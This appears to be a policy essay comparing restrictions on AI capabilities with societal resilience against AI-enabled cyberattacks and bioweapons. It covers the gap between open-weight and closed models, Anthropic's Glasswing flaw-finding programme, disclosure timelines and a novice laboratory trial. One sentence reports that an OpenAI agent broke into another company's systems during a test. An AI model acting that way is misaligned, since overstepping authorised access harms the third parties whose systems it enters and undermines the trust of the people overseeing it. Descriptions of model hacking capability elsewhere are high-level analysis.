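In cybersecurity the gap seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026 the top open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested GLM-5.2 a few months before. On 70 short tasks testing particular skills, the model matched closed models released four months earlier. On multi-step attacks against simulated company networks, it matched one released almost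 seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Estimates of how far open models lag can depend as much on the choice of test as on the subject tested. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on an online forum, compared results on 17 tests of various abilities. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

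| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of the best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, on average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks; attacks on simulated networks | 4 months; almost 7 months |
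| Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests; private tests | 4–6 months; 8–10 months |

A single figure for cybersecurity can also hide differences between the steps of an attack. Z.ai's own figures, reproduced in KIberblick, show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding known flaws, but still behind both at turning flaws into working attacks. A restriction on those two models therefore delayed only part of what an attacker needs.

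All these figures count from a closed model's release or test, and developers may have had the same ability privately for some time before. The full delay may therefore be longer, but the extra months are of little use to a hospital that doesn't yet know about the capability.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She accepts that AI could help terrorists cause mass deaths and that society isn't ready. But because the cost of any given capability keeps falling, she thinks an indefinite ban would have to become more and more intrusive while working less and less well.

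Her alternative is to treat the delay as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Against cyberattacks, defenders could warn and help the operators of critical infrastructure, and build the newest AI capabilities into defensive software. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and watch for outbreaks. On this view, a temporary restriction is still useful because it lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because people can start preparing before a capability arrives.

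By the same logic, the six-month restriction in the invented example was worth much more to a government that used the time to patch. Toner and Carlsmith disagree less than their titles suggest. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument and doubts that adaptation would work against it. She also thinks chip controls could be realistic for frontier targets, the kind Carlsmith's brakes would need.

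Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances quickly and several new threats arrive at once. There have been two partial tests since she wrote.

### Did anyone use the delay?

In cybersecurity, the buffer began no later than April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It ended, at least in part, less than five months after that announcement, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Fasano and colleagues describe both models as having strong abilities to build complete attacks unaided, though this doesn't mean they are equally capable.

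Defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the agencies that such capabilities could no longer be kept from malicious users. That may be true in the long run, but the restriction wasn't pointless if it let defenders find thousands of flaws first. How much it helped depends on how many of those flaws the software's owners repaired before August.

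It is less clear that the delay was long enough. So many critical flaws were announced in October that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes reports that emergency responders were under strain, but thinks this "seems like the system working", with more people brought in to repair the internet. The evidence fits that reading, since a flaw has to become known before anyone can fix it. But it also fits the possibility that the delay ended with much of the repair work still to do. We can't tell which is right from the number of announced flaws, though the number of successful attacks might help.

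The last stage of a repair is a particular weakness because users remain open to attack until they receive the update, even if the software maker has finished the fix. A report that Epoch AI published in late October found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

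The biological case began earlier, in 2025, when OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear enough forecast to start preparing. By mid-2026, according to The Next Web, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, so it had probably passed the level OpenAI described, although good test results do not show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. The warning therefore gave more than a year to prepare, much longer than the usual gap between closed and open-weight models, because OpenAI issued it before its own models had the capability.

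Preparation was still patchy. Gandhi and colleagues found in 2025 that Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, although screening is among the simpler measures on Toner's list. A government can introduce such a rule or stockpile masks within a year or so. A universal flu vaccine, also on her list, would probably take much longer to develop than any buffer has lasted so far.

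Planning is harder still because nobody knows in advance when a buffer will end. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, Axios reported. Later measurements put Chinese open-weight models about six months behind or less. AISI also found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. In the invented example, patching took six months to have any effect, so if the buffer lasted four or five months, a government that waited for the first dangerous model before paying for patches would see no benefit until a month or two after the buffer ended.

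## What can resilience and defensive measures do?

Unlike restrictions, defensive measures can keep reducing harm after a dangerous capability has spread. Most lower exposure or vulnerability by keeping attacks from reaching people, limiting the damage or speeding up recovery. Their main weaknesses are that hardly anyone has tested them against AI, and that the organisations that would have to carry them out often gain too little from them to pay for them.

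### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps. A developer creates a capability (*development*), users gain access to it (*diffusion*), and someone uses it in a way that could cause harm (*use*). The use leads to a harmful event (*initial harm*), which has wider consequences (*impact*). Capability restrictions act on development and diffusion. Societal adaptation takes those two steps as given and acts on the other three. Society can *avoid* harmful use by making it harder or more costly, *defend* against the initial harm when such use happens anyway, and *remedy* the consequences when the defence fails.

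Their running example is *spear phishing*, in which a criminal tailors a message to trick a particular person into giving access to a computer system. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells the files to a foreign government that copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

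To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, and governments can deter attackers beforehand with a credible threat of punishment. To defend itself, the company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can plant misleading documents among the real ones. The government can also discourage experts from working for the foreign buyer, which may need their know-how to use what it bought.

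*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay by one of the researchers, applies the same scheme to financial scams and adds two measures, spam filters and compensation. The table sorts all these measures by the factor each one changes.

| Measure | Point of action | Factor it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide employees' contact details | Avoid | Exposure: criminals can reach fewer people |
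| Threaten punishment | Avoid | Hazard: fewer criminals try |
| Filter spam | Defend | Exposure: fewer emails arrive |
| Train staff and flag suspicious emails | Defend | Vulnerability: fewer people fall for them |
| Limit access to sensitive files | Defend | Vulnerability: a deceived employee can give away less |
| Plant misleading documents | Remedy | Vulnerability: the stolen files are less useful |
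| Discourage experts from helping the buyer | Remedy | Vulnerability: the buyer can do less with the files |
| Compensate victims | Remedy | Coping capacity: victims recover sooner |

Punishment changes neither the AI model nor who can get it, so Bernardi and colleagues count it as adaptation. But it also reduces the number of attacks, which was the hazard in the invented hospital example. The division between restriction and adaptation therefore does not quite match the division between hazard and the other factors, and an official who treats them as the same could overlook policing.

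Compensation is unusual too, because it mostly moves a loss from the victim to an insurer or taxpayer. It can still prevent further harm, such as a victim losing their home. A government could also take more drastic steps, such as rerunning an election if AI-made videos mislead voters. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have each rerun all or part of an election, though Bernardi and colleagues urge caution about doing so.

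Some defences also hold up better than others as AI improves. Suppose criminals send 1,000 emails to a company. A filter stops 90% of them, 10% of the employees who receive one fall for it, and 5% of employees can open the sensitive files. On average, 0.5 emails lead to a breach. If a better AI model writes emails that pass the filter half the time and fool 30% of readers, the average rises to 7.5. The filter and staff training both rely on recognising fakes, so both become less effective. The limit on access doesn't rely on this, so it still prevents 95% of the breaches that would otherwise occur.

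### Resilience as the capacity to adapt

No list of measures stays current for long. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe a cycle that society has to keep repeating:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Carry out the suitable ones and measure how well they work.

They define *resilience* as society's capacity to carry out this cycle, which is narrower than the usual definition and closer to adaptive capacity. A hospital with excellent backups that never checks for new threats would be resilient in the everyday sense, because it could recover from an attack, but it would do badly at the first step of the cycle.

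Earlier information gives people more time to act. Before a model exists, governments can learn something from developers' reports of the computing power they are using. Later they can draw on safety tests, data on how customers use the model, and incident reports. Bernardi and colleagues describe a case in which two US research agencies paid for work to protect infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to become widespread.

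*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites road safety as an encouraging example. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and cars were not getting slower. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. The example shows that a society can make a dangerous technology much safer while using more of it. It is less encouraging about how quickly society can adapt, because those changes took decades and open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

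Society also took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Bernardi and colleagues recognise this problem and give three reasons why known remedies go unused: too few people understand them, institutions lack the money or skill, and countries fail to coordinate. Some harm may also become irreversible before the cycle finishes. Partly for this reason, they recommend that developers release models in stages to give everyone else more time. A staged release restricts diffusion by their own definition, so their adaptation plan depends on some restriction.

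### Untested measures and missing incentives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts resilience measures by how they deal with a shock. A hospital can *resist* a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity besides a password. It can *absorb* the attack by cutting off infected computers while backup systems run essential services, and *recover* by restoring its records from offline copies without paying a ransom. It can *adapt* by reporting the incident so that others can learn from it. The same scheme applies to epidemics, where measures include contact tracing and stockpiles of medicine, and to fake media, where they include public education, labels and corrections.

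These examples come from threats that did not involve AI. Many of them probably also apply to AI threats, since a restored backup works equally well whoever or whatever wrote the malicious code. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. What works may also depend on a community's language, income and institutions.

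Measures in one place can fail because of weaknesses elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An official who had assessed only the airports would have overestimated how fast air travel could recover.

Bengio and colleagues also explain that private organisations spend too little on resilience because its benefits spread across society, while whoever pays for it bears the whole cost. In the invented example, each of the 1,000 sites loses an average of $1 million a year, so patching that cuts the failure rate by 30% prevents $300,000 of harm per site and is worth doing if it costs $200,000. But suppose a hospital bears only 40% of the harm from an attack, and patients, insurers and neighbouring hospitals bear the rest. Patching then saves the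 hospital $120,000, which is $80,000 less than it costs, so a hospital that considers only its own budget won't do it.

A government can close that gap by paying hospitals through grants, tax credits or its own purchasing. It can also use liability law and insurance to make whoever causes or permits the harm bear more of the cost. Developers have a similar incentive problem because they too bear only part of the harm their models might do. Bengio and colleagues describe both kinds of incentive without recommending either, and note that governments still have to decide how much of the cost to cover themselves.

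### The argument for putting resilience first

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) go further and argue that resilience should be the main strategy against catastrophic risks. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think people will remain in control of it and that its effects will take decades because organisations change slowly.

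They know that other experts expect an uncontrollable superintelligence, and they doubt that evidence will settle the disagreement soon. They also don't think officials can settle it by estimating probabilities, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. So they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They object to limiting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

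Many resilience measures pass this test. Protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early warning systems and requiring companies to report incidents would all be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies. They are more cautious about measures such as encouraging open-weight models, which would spread defensive tools and reduce the power of a few companies but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue such measures for now but be ready to change course.

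They argue against restriction, which they call *nonproliferation*, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They add that restriction creates new weaknesses. With fewer suppliers, more systems would share the same vulnerabilities, like those that let malicious programs spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping a model secret is also badly prepared for a leak. Many defences don't depend on AI. For example, limits on access to dangerous biological materials work against terrorists whether they got their instructions from a chatbot or a library.

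The point about leaks is convincing, because a restriction offers no protection once it has failed. Other parts of the argument are weaker. A government can't change course once a developer has published a model's weights. "No regret" policies also cost money, and a ministry that knows twenty measures would all help still doesn't know which five to fund. Restriction also doesn't have to draw attention away from defence. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview kept the model from most people while defenders used it to find flaws.

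The biggest difficulty may be slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they find this reassuring. But these organisations, such as hospitals and power companies, are the ones that need new defences, while criminals don't have to wait for a regulator's approval or retrain a workforce. Slow adoption limits accidents but may also widen the gap between attackers and defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by proposing incentives for defenders to adopt AI, though they don't show that incentives would work quickly enough.

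In a more recent essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence. Like the argument of the 2025 essay, theirs can hold even if technical progress is fast, but only if institutions have time to act.

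### Favouring defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a different reason to invest in defence. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he argues that where defence is easy, people can protect themselves without giving a central authority power over everyone else. He therefore thinks societies should deliberately speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as protection against disease, secure software and tools that help people judge information. He calls this approach "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, and presents it as an alternative both to developing everything as fast as possible and to letting a few organisations control AI.

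Bernardi and colleagues cite the essay when they recommend that governments encourage AI companies to supply defensive tools. They suggest that defenders with the newest models might repair flaws faster than attackers with older models can exploit them.

Defensive technology can be hard to tell from offensive technology. Bengio and colleagues report that Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, helped stop an attempt to exploit one in 2025. An attacker could use a similar agent to find flaws to exploit, so such a tool is defensive only if defenders get it first and act on what it finds. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that biological attack is currently easier than defence and that AI may widen the difference.

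Other technologies raise this problem much less. The US research programme TRACTOR aims to translate old software into a programming language that rules out a common class of flaws, and an attacker gains little from software with fewer flaws. Air filters and protective equipment are also hard to turn into weapons. Buterin's argument is strongest for technologies like these. For dual-use tools, somebody still has to decide who gets access, which brings back some of the central control he hopes to avoid.

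### Who pays for resilience?

The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation pledged $25 billion for both AI resilience and research on curing diseases, according to its announcement, *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba). It expects to spend the money "in the years ahead", but the announcement gives no deadline or split between the two. Press reports often overstate the pledge by counting the full $25 billion as resilience funding, as Woollaston (2026) does in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

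Actual spending is much smaller. In mid-2026 the foundation was finalising a little over $130 million in resilience grants. The most recent figures for its work as a whole come from *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026), and are best treated as rough because an AI system wrote this Chinese article from public information. The article puts the foundation's grants at about $41 million in 2025 and at $1 billion approved over eight months of 2026, of which the foundation had paid out several hundred million. These totals include work that has little to do with resilience against attacks. For example, one programme described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) gives $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, including arts groups and local news organisations.

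It is also unclear what counts as resilience. Zaremba lists biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models themselves, but in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, making a model safer is mostly a capability restriction. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) puts model safety under a separate heading and uses "AI resilience" for education, help for workers and measures against deepfakes. Woollaston asked more than 50 experts about the term, and they didn't entirely agree on its meaning. Adding up everyone's "resilience" budgets would therefore give a misleading total.

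The foundation had about $167 billion in assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of this is a stake in OpenAI, not cash, so the foundation can pay for more defence when the company's value rises. But the stake also gives it a financial interest in the success of a company whose models add to the hazard, so it might find it awkward to fund research that supports strict limits on OpenAI.

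OpenAI has committed $1 billion to help the operators of essential American services defend against cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). Part of this help is AI tools, so the sum is hard to compare with a cash grant. OpenAI made the commitment less than two months after one of its agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

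Public money avoids this conflict of interest, but there is far less of it. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect society's systems. Bengio and colleagues compare such sums with the $500 billion over four years that OpenAI and its partners have pledged for computing infrastructure. The comparison shows how little of the industry's money has gone into finding out how much resilience should cost. It doesn't show how much should be spent on resilience itself, since a cheap measure may be enough.

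### Does resilience shift the burden?

Critics worry that talk of resilience lets developers off too lightly. Simons and colleagues set out the objection that the word can make new technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to people further down the line, who then have to "adjust". They note that technology companies have used the word to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. In the spear-phishing example, the developer earns money from the AI model, the company that receives the emails pays for training, and the victim of a scam may lose their savings.

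Bernardi and colleagues reply that adaptation doesn't license developers to release risky models, and that restrictions remain crucial. That is a fair defence of their proposal, but it won't stop a company from using the word "adaptation" differently. Simons and colleagues respond by assessing what companies add to society's resilience, as they did with Microsoft. This can show when a company is leaving the work to others, though it can't force the company to do its share.

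A stronger reply is that the organisation carrying out a measure doesn't have to pay for all of it. Only a hospital can repair its own computers, but a levy on AI developers could help fund the work. In the invented example, each site was $80,000 a year short of breaking even on patching, so the levy would have to raise $80 million a year to cover all 1,000 sites. Narayanan and Kapoor already suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, which they say AI has harmed. The same reasoning would apply to hospitals that need better defences because of AI.

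Liability would link payment more closely to fault, but victims would often struggle to prove which model an attacker used. Neither method works well against a foreign developer that gives its weights away, because the developer may have no local revenue to tax and victims may have no practical way to sue it. Taxpayers or the hospitals then bear the cost, even though they didn't create the danger.

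## How do restriction and defence compare for cyberattacks and biological weapons?

For cyberattacks, the evidence favours defence, with a short restriction to give defenders a head start. A longer restriction is justified for biological weapons, because some of the main defences have to reach whole populations, which can take years. The evidence on cyberattacks is better. In 2026, defenders spent months using strong AI models to find and repair software flaws, and some published counts of these flaws. For biology, the most direct evidence is a laboratory trial of AI models that are now more than a year old.

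### The two risks side by side

| | Criminals use AI to attack hospitals | Someone uses AI to help cause an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | A model that can find flaws and build attacks, in the hands of criminals | A model that gives real help with a biological weapon, in the hands of someone with the intent, materials and skill to use it |
| **Exposure** | Hospitals whose computers the attackers can reach | Nearly everyone, if the disease spreads easily |
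| **Vulnerability** | Unrepaired flaws, weak passwords, networks without internal barriers | Lack of immunity, poor general health |
| **Coping capacity** | Backups, paper procedures | Hospital beds, medicines, trained emergency workers |

Cyberattacks and biological weapons differ most in exposure. A hospital can take a computer off the internet in minutes, but each person who catches a contagious disease can expose others to it. Some malicious programs also spread by themselves, but an operator can disconnect the infected machines and restore them from backups.

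There are also many more cyberattackers, because ransomware is profitable and very few people want to start an epidemic. If a restriction stops 90% of attempts of each kind, 100 of every 1,000 ransomware attempts still go ahead, and hospitals need almost the same defences as before. If there would have been only one biological attempt, the restriction has a 90% chance of stopping it and may be the only protection needed that year.

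### Why the same skill serves attackers and defenders

An AI model finds a flaw in a program by reading the code, looking for a likely mistake and running the program to check whether the mistake is real. The result is the same whoever asked for it, so a defender can use it to write a repair and an attacker can use it to break in.

Defenders and attackers each have some advantages in cyberattacks. A software maker can search its code for flaws before releasing it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works and doesn't have to worry about disrupting anyone's business. The maker has to test that a repair doesn't break something else, and a hospital may have to test it again before installing it on machines that patients depend on.

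The time taken to install a fix can therefore determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose attackers first learn of a flaw by studying the published fix, and a hospital takes 20 days to install that fix. If the attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, they are too late. If an AI model cuts their time to 2 days, the hospital is open to attack for 18 days. Installing the fix within 5 days would reduce that to 3. Writing the fix faster wouldn't help in this case, because the attackers only start work when the software maker publishes it. It would help if they had already found the flaw themselves.

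The 2-day figure is invented, but Epoch AI's Firefox tests showed that AI can already build this kind of attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) advises organisations to test and install fixes sooner, and to take precautions that don't depend on any one fix, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity and detailed logs. These measures have long been recommended, and they are among the easiest ways to reduce vulnerability because a hospital can adopt many of them without waiting for a software maker.

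Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders eventually, because developers will use it to catch mistakes before release. Until then it expects a risky period in which people find flaws quickly but repair them slowly. Anthropic sells the models that would do this work, so it has an interest in the optimistic part of the forecast. The forecast also applies only to software that somebody still maintains. Better models won't bring fixes to a hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business.

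### Who got early access, and what they found

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

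Anthropic then widened access in stages. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it combined the programme with a separate scheme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. By comparison, Z.ai gave its security partners only two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

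Most hospitals would never have become partners, but they didn't need to, because they mostly run software that other organisations write. When those organisations repair their products, hospitals that install the repairs become less vulnerable. This is efficient, because work by a few hundred organisations can protect millions of others.

### How much did they fix?

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws found in these projects. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the count excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

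| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to open-source projects | Known repairs | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 530 (high or critical severity only) | 75 | 14% |
| 2 November | 5,087 (all severities) | 217 | 4% |
| 30 November | 5,087 (all severities) | 629 | 12% |

The November figures come from two EconoTimes reports, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Known repairs nearly tripled in four weeks. Better counting may explain some of the increase, since Anthropic had said in May that it was probably missing repairs that projects made without announcing them.

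Even the highest of these shares is low, mainly because there are too few people to check and repair the flaws. By October, Anthropic had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers then took an average of two weeks to repair a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

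The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic's list grew by nearly 12,000 possible flaws but only 15 repairs between early September and early November. Outside reviewers had confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but every false or trivial report takes up a volunteer's time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service as not being security flaws, confirmed 6 as minor and had yet to assess 9.

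VulnCheck also linked 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and found that attackers had used only two of them. This could mean either that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers or that users installed the repairs in time. The count of 442 also suggests that Anthropic's list undercounts repairs at 217, because software makers often publish a catalogue entry together with a fix.

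The criticism is convincing about volunteers, but it has little bearing on the partners. Companies that repair their own code seem to be much faster. Business customers used a less capable Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the difference largely to their owning the code. If that is right, paying open-source maintainers would probably reduce vulnerability more than finding another 10,000 flaws for them to check.

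### When two models find the same flaw

Software makers have usually had 90 days to fix a flaw before the people who found it publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so nobody can expect it to stay secret for three months. This fits VulnCheck's figures, in which the number of duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November, although a change in record-keeping may explain some of the increase.

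When attackers are likely to find the same flaws as defenders, delaying a repair is more dangerous, but each repair is also more valuable. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its maker repairs 100 of them. If attackers find flaws at random, there is a 90% chance that the next one they find is unrepaired. If their model tends to find the same flaws as the maker's model, the chance is much lower. Defenders who get a strong model first can therefore remove the flaws that attackers are most likely to find later, but only if they finish the repairs.

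A shorter deadline can also help attackers, who will learn about an unrepaired flaw when it is published if the software's maker misses the deadline. Anthropic will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. Successful attacks on these systems may do the most harm, so the average repair time could be short even though the most important repairs are slow.

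### HAWK, a flaw found before anyone depended on it

A *digital signature* lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Future quantum computers could break most of the signature methods in use today, and HAWK was a proposed method designed to withstand them. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much faster attack, with occasional guidance from one non-specialist researcher. The work took about 60 hours and cost around $100,000.

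For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the intended security but removed much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026 and that HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. Anthropic had told the designers privately in June, so they took longer than a day to respond. The withdrawal was easy because nobody had deployed HAWK, so exposure was almost zero and no bank or hospital had to change anything.

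The episode is weaker evidence that AI can replace experts than the 60 hours might suggest. Earlier researchers had come close, and a person reached similar results later the same week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It does show that a flaw is easiest to deal with before anyone depends on the product. A competition that tests every candidate with the strongest available models would use the same dangerous skill to prevent exposure.

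A similar discovery about a method already in use would be far more serious. In December 2026 Claude found a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two current standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is far from practical and the standards remain secure against it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). If it had been practical, organisations would have had to replace the encryption in products already in use, because withdrawing a proposal would not have protected anyone.

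The population is already exposed to any new disease, whereas a software product can be withdrawn before release. Defenders against biological weapons therefore have to stop the attack beforehand or protect people where they live and work.

### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

AI models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI supplies that skill. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices were randomly divided into two groups and attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet.

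AI made no significant difference to the main result. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a moderate drawback and a large benefit.

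The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about people with some training, who might need help with only one or two steps, and about current models. On one academic cybersecurity test, the share of flaws the best models could find rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, and models' ability to help with laboratory work may have risen quickly too. A written test can't show whether it has, so someone would need to repeat the laboratory trial.

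### Where company thresholds stand

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The trial's result is compatible with this decision, since a trial with nine successes could not rule out such help either.

Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

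The two thresholds call for different policies. Despite restrictions, people can already get some help with known weapons from open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. Companies can still make misuse harder by keeping safeguards on their own models, but they can't recall models people have already downloaded. If no available model has crossed the higher threshold, restriction can still keep that capability from spreading at all.

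Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways to get more out of an AI system without training a better model. Users can give it more computing time, build better tools around it, or supply it with special assets such as restricted data. The first two are cheap, and published methods for building good tools spread freely. This weakens restrictions on cyber capabilities, since an attacker can make up for a weaker model with better software. Few people hold special assets, however, so governments and laboratories that control access to dangerous biological data and materials may be able to maintain that restriction for longer than any AI developer can maintain its own.

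### Four biological defences

The table compares four measures that would help against many biological attacks, whether or not the attacker used AI.

| Measure | Factor it changes | Whom it protects | Cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DNA synthesis screening** | Hazard: fewer people can obtain dangerous material | Everyone, if all suppliers take part | Low for each order | About a year for a national rule |
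| **Disease surveillance** | Coping capacity: officials can react sooner | People in monitored areas first | Low for each person covered | Months for one site, years for a network |
| **Air filtration** | Exposure: people breathe in less of the pathogen | People in equipped rooms | Moderate, and repeated for every room | Days for one room, years for a country |
| **Vaccine stockpiles** | Vulnerability: more people are immune | People who receive a dose that works | High | Weeks if the right vaccine exists, otherwise months or years |

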